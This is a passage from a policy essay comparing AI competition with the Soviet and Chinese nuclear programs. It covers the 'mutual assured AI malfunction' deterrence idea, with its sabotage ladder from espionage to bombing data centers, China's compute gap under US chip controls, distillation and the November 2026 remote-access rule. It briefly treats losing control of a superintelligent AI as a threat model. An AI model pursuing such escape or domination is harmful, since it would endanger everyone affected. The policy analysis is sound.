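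The risk of losing control therefore makes restraint more likely in AI than in the nuclear cases, but only if a government takes the risk seriously and thinks its rival may hold back too. This risk could restrain the leader as well as the follower, whereas the discouragement effect starts with the weaker side.

### Deterrence by sabotage

During the American nuclear monopoly and in the early 1960s, only the United States could seriously consider using force to stop a rival's nuclear program. Today the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either could damage the data centers where the other's companies train AI.

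Hendrycks and colleagues think this mutual vulnerability could deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have ruined both. If one state raced toward superintelligence, its rivals would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI, so they would have reason to stop it. They could start with spying and then secretly corrupt the training process. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on the data centers' power and cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centers. A state that expected this response would have little reason to race.

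They think a state could not escape the threat by building underground. Construction might take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage the project. To keep a crisis from escalating, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation and to put large data centers far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a center that only runs consumer services.

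Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several objections. If AI projects became hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles might be the only way left to threaten them, and firing them could start a nuclear war. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let developers train advanced AI without huge data centers, leaving rivals no obvious target. Deterrence also works only if each government believes the others consider superintelligence dangerous enough to attack. They still do not reject the idea, because a race could also lead to war and sabotage might at least buy time. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff would be temporary.

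Governments also might not carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that either might risk war if the rival seemed close to a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney sees a significant risk of an attack before one state gets superintelligence. The argument relies on Fearon's older theory that states may go to war because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. A state close to superintelligence could promise not to dominate its rivals, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had superintelligence.

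The attackers would also need good intelligence. A large data center is easy to see from above, but photographs would not show what was happening inside, as with the Lanzhou enrichment plant. A government might act too late if it waited for clear evidence, but if it acted on a guess, it might start a war by attacking a data center that only ran a commercial product, such as a customer-service chatbot.

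Nuclear weapons make it harder for an AI leader to discourage a follower by threatening an attack. Bombing Chinese data centers today would be much more dangerous for the United States than bombing Lanzhou would have been in 1964, when China could not strike American cities. Secret sabotage is safer for the leader but deters the follower less. In the earlier example, the lowest chance of finishing that a state could accept was about half as high when it risked only its program as when it also risked its government.

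The follower in an AI race can also sabotage the leader, which neither Stalin nor Mao could realistically have done. A state that stops trying to match its rival's AI can still try to hold the rival back. That makes dropping out of the race more attractive than it was in the nuclear cases, but it does not make the leader safer. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to military force. They argue that a follower has less reason to attack if it expects to win, but that it will expect to win only if the race is close, in which case neither side can spare much time for safety.

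## Catching up in AI: China under American chip controls

China is the main follower in AI, and the United States is again trying to slow a rival by denying it a scarce input. In October 2022 the US government began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Four years later, Chinese developers have far less compute (the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models) than American developers, but by most measures their best models are only months behind.

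Like Stalin and Mao, Chinese AI companies have kept going despite a large American lead. But they can learn from the leader in ways that no bomb program could, and they can earn money while behind.

### Uranium and chips

Washington and its allies have much more control over chips than they ever had over uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and when Groves bought up the rich ore, Soviet miners dug poorer ore instead. But advanced chips come from only a few factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors for Nvidia, the leading American designer. Two South Korean companies and one American company make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to such processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

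China can partly make up for poor chips by using more of them. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, connects 384 processors in a single system, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. China also has plenty of electricity to run the extra chips. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 is about half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

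Memory is an even tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. It expects half of the total to use slower memory and the rest to use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. That stockpile resembles the captured German uranium that got the Soviet program started. But Soviet-controlled mines soon replaced the German uranium, and Chinese memory factories are not growing nearly as fast. If Huawei had to rely on those factories alone, its output of computing power could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

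Chips also lose their value quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country had an eighth of that capacity and added nothing, its share would fall to less than 4 percent after one year and about 1 percent after two. Plutonium made in 1949, by contrast, would still work in a bomb today. Chip controls can therefore hurt a country even if they start late, whereas denying the Soviet Union uranium mattered much less once it had enough for its first reactors.

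### How large the compute gap is

Some of the best evidence comes from satellite photographs of a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment on its buildings, then worked out which Huawei chips were available to fill it. They estimated that the site's chips together are as powerful as 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

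Because capacity grows so fast, 7 percent means a lag of about two years. In August 2024 the largest AI data center in the world was about as powerful as Horinger in August 2026. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, so it will probably fall further behind.

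China as a whole is better off than this one site suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. Most of this is Chinese-made chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The rest was bought legally or smuggled.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. It also expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. These figures contradict a Huawei executive's 2025 claim, reported in Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs.

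All these estimates depend on knowing what China has been able to buy or smuggle. A large undiscovered supply of foreign memory could mislead analysts, as unknown uranium mines misled the CIA in the 1940s. But the supply would have to be enormous to close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

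### How far the models trail

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates it at four months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

Other estimates compare scores on standard tests. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6 percent gap in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

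| What is compared | How far China trails |
|---|---|
| Largest AI data center | About 7 percent of the American capacity, or two years |
| Output of AI computing power, Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | Less than 4 percent |
| Performance of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips | Three to four years |
| Open-weight models and the American frontier | Four months |
| Test scores of the best models | 3 to 6 percent |

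Test scores can make a follower look closer than it is. If one model answers 97 percent of questions correctly and another 94 percent, the gap is only three points, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. The size of the gap also depends on which tests are used. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but Bloomberg Intelligence later found a much larger gap on its own measure.

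Even so, Chinese models are clearly closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are, partly because Chinese companies have learned to train models more efficiently. A company can also put most of its chips into one important model, so a shortage may mainly limit how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. But much of the explanation is probably that Chinese developers learn from American ones.

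### Learning from the leader

Kurchatov depended on spies because most American atomic research was secret. But AI companies publish some of their methods, and Chinese developers can study any open-weight model. They can also hire people who have worked or studied in the United States, as China's missile program did with Qian Xuesen. Theft continues too, and in January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing company files about AI chips and data centers to benefit China.

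The newest method is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers might include worked solutions to hard programming problems, which would be slow and expensive for human experts to write. The follower gets much of what the leader learned by trial and error without repeating all the trials.

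American companies try to prevent this. In July 2026, Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, was accused of improperly extracting capabilities from American models while developing its Kimi K3 model, and of using Nvidia chips covered by export controls (Yu, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, 2026). By November, new safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing Chinese developers down, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). One source said the safeguards had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese company.

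A Chinese company can distill an American model only if the developer lets outsiders use it or the company steals access. Fuchs could copy plans at Los Alamos even though the United States was not selling atomic bombs. If American developers used their best models only for their own research, China might fall behind faster than the current gap suggests.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China could achieve with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down to work on safety. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, Chinese developers would slow down too, and the Americans could pause for longer without losing their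 lead. By contrast, once Soviet physicists had the Nagasaki design, a pause at Los Alamos would not have delayed their first test.

### A frontier that keeps moving

A first bomb test is a fixed target. The design that Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union in 1945 was still good enough in 1949, and no later American advance could undo the Soviet test. In AI, a model only as good as the best one from four years ago would attract few customers, so a follower has to keep paying for new chips and training just to stay the same number of months behind.

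Spending on AI never ends, which should make a follower easier to discourage. But an AI company, unlike Mao, does not have to finish a long program before it benefits. It can sell each model as soon as it is ready, and a model a few months old is good enough for many uses if it is cheap. According to the Business Times, a key advantage of Chinese companies is that they can develop competitive models at much lower cost.

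Private investment has therefore been much larger than in the Soviet or Chinese bomb program, which had no customers and relied entirely on the state. In February 2025 Alibaba, China's largest online retailer, announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI and cloud computing. Z.AI went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors may be wrong about future profits, but the hope of profit can lead them to fund these companies even if they don't fear American domination.

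Unlike the contest in the model, the AI market can have several winners, including companies that never lead, so even a large American lead gives a Chinese company little reason to quit. That Chinese companies keep competing is therefore weak evidence that fear overcomes the discouragement of being behind.

### The rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad that they could not legally import. On 19 November 2026, a new rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted such rentals. The bureau says the rule is meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls (BIS 2026).

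According to Morrison Foerster's legal summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold for significant computing power is roughly 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Linked data centers are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on.

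The rule threatens one of China's two largest sources of compute. Earlier in November, Moonshot was reportedly trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company normally leaves six months between major releases and expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had hoped to release its delayed model by the end of 2026, but the release could slip into 2027.

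If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before, Moonshot would be about three months further behind on average, but its total lag would not double. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says that Chinese models may trail by up to nine months. Such a delay would hurt sales, but it would matter much more if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

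These forecasts come from unnamed people who spoke when the rule was only a week old. Chinese companies may get licenses, find ways around the rule or switch to Huawei's chips faster than the forecasters expect. Switching will be hard for now. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China.

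### What Beijing is paying for

The Chinese government has spent heavily on making chips at home. It created a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added a second phase in 2019 and a third in 2024. The third has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. Together, the three equal about 2.4 percent of government spending in 2024, whereas the bomb program cost more than a third of the 1957 state budget. The chip industry also gets tax breaks, cheap loans and money from local governments, but China can still pay for chip factories with much less sacrifice than it made for the bomb.

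Chinese officials often compare the AI effort to the old weapons program, which they call "two bombs, one satellite" for China's nuclear weapons, its missiles and the satellite it launched in 1970. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has urged scientists to carry on the program's spirit. His government also promotes a "new whole-nation system," in which the state directs companies and laboratories toward technologies that China cannot reliably buy. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to use this system for AI, and especially to master advanced chips and basic software.

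The comparison suits officials because it implies that China can overcome foreign embargoes if it works hard enough. But it leaves out the Soviet help China had with the bomb. And the weapons program needed only enough enriched uranium for a few bombs, while a chip industry has to make millions of products at a price customers will pay.

### Is Beijing racing to superintelligence?

Spending on chips does not show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. China would need chips for factories, phones, weapons and ordinary AI services even if nobody believed superintelligence was possible.

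Some evidence does point toward a race. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive spoke publicly about developing superintelligence. The central government has also backed a rapid expansion of computing centers (Tao 2025, *China's AI compute centers*). But the most ambitious statements come from company leaders, who have reason to impress investors and recruits, and most of the new computing centers could just as well run everyday services.

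The evidence against a race is stronger. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear race. Chinese companies publish models that anyone, including Americans, can download, and a government that expected AI to bring world domination would probably stop them. The State Council's main AI plan, issued in August 2025, is mostly about spreading AI through the economy and aims for 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

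Chinese officials have also turned down compute. In 2025 they discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip that Washington had allowed China to import. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress* describes growing official pressure to use Chinese chips. Avoiding Nvidia chips slows Chinese developers now in return for less dependence on American chips later. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would have good reason to take every chip it could get.

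Unlike Stalin and Mao, who pooled scarce people and equipment to build the bomb, the Chinese government has not gathered the country's chips in one place. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 in total. Some are abroad, and not all of the rest are suitable for a single training run, but the state could have assembled a much larger site than Horinger.

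China could still run a secret program, since photographs of a data center do not show what its owners are training. But a program large enough to overtake the American companies would need a great many chips, and taking them from Chinese companies would be hard to hide.

China could still decide to race. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race may push it into one. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is already racing. Dulles's boasts about nuclear pressure may have had a similar effect on Mao. Chinese leaders may also read the chip controls as proof that Washington takes the race seriously.

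### What the controls have changed

There is little sign that the controls have discouraged Chinese companies from trying to catch up, though they have slowed some of them. A company can work as hard as before and still release its models later. In the contest model, the weaker side chooses to spend less, whereas Chinese companies would buy more computing power if they could get it.

The controls have clearly led Chinese companies to work on efficiency, rent chips abroad and adapt their software to Huawei's processors. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

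The controls have probably also increased spending on Chinese chips. The Chinese government already wanted self-sufficiency, and had started its chip fund eight years before the 2022 controls. But the fund's third and largest phase came after the controls, which also gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Epoch AI's rough figures suggest that Nvidia's chip delivers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's newest one, so few companies would choose Huawei's on price and performance alone.

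Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the United States should sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep depending on American technology. Khrushchev gave up that kind of influence over Mao when he withheld the bomb model. The argument against Huang is that China could use the chips immediately. Washington has allowed China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of them would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

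Commercial motives can explain most of what Chinese AI companies do, but they cannot explain why the government presses those companies to use worse chips. That policy makes sense if Chinese leaders fear that the United States will cut off whatever they come to depend on, as it did in 2022 and again in November 2026. The Soviet Union did the same to Mao in 1960. This fear would be a reason to build a chip industry even if Chinese leaders never came to believe that the first country with superintelligence would rule the others.
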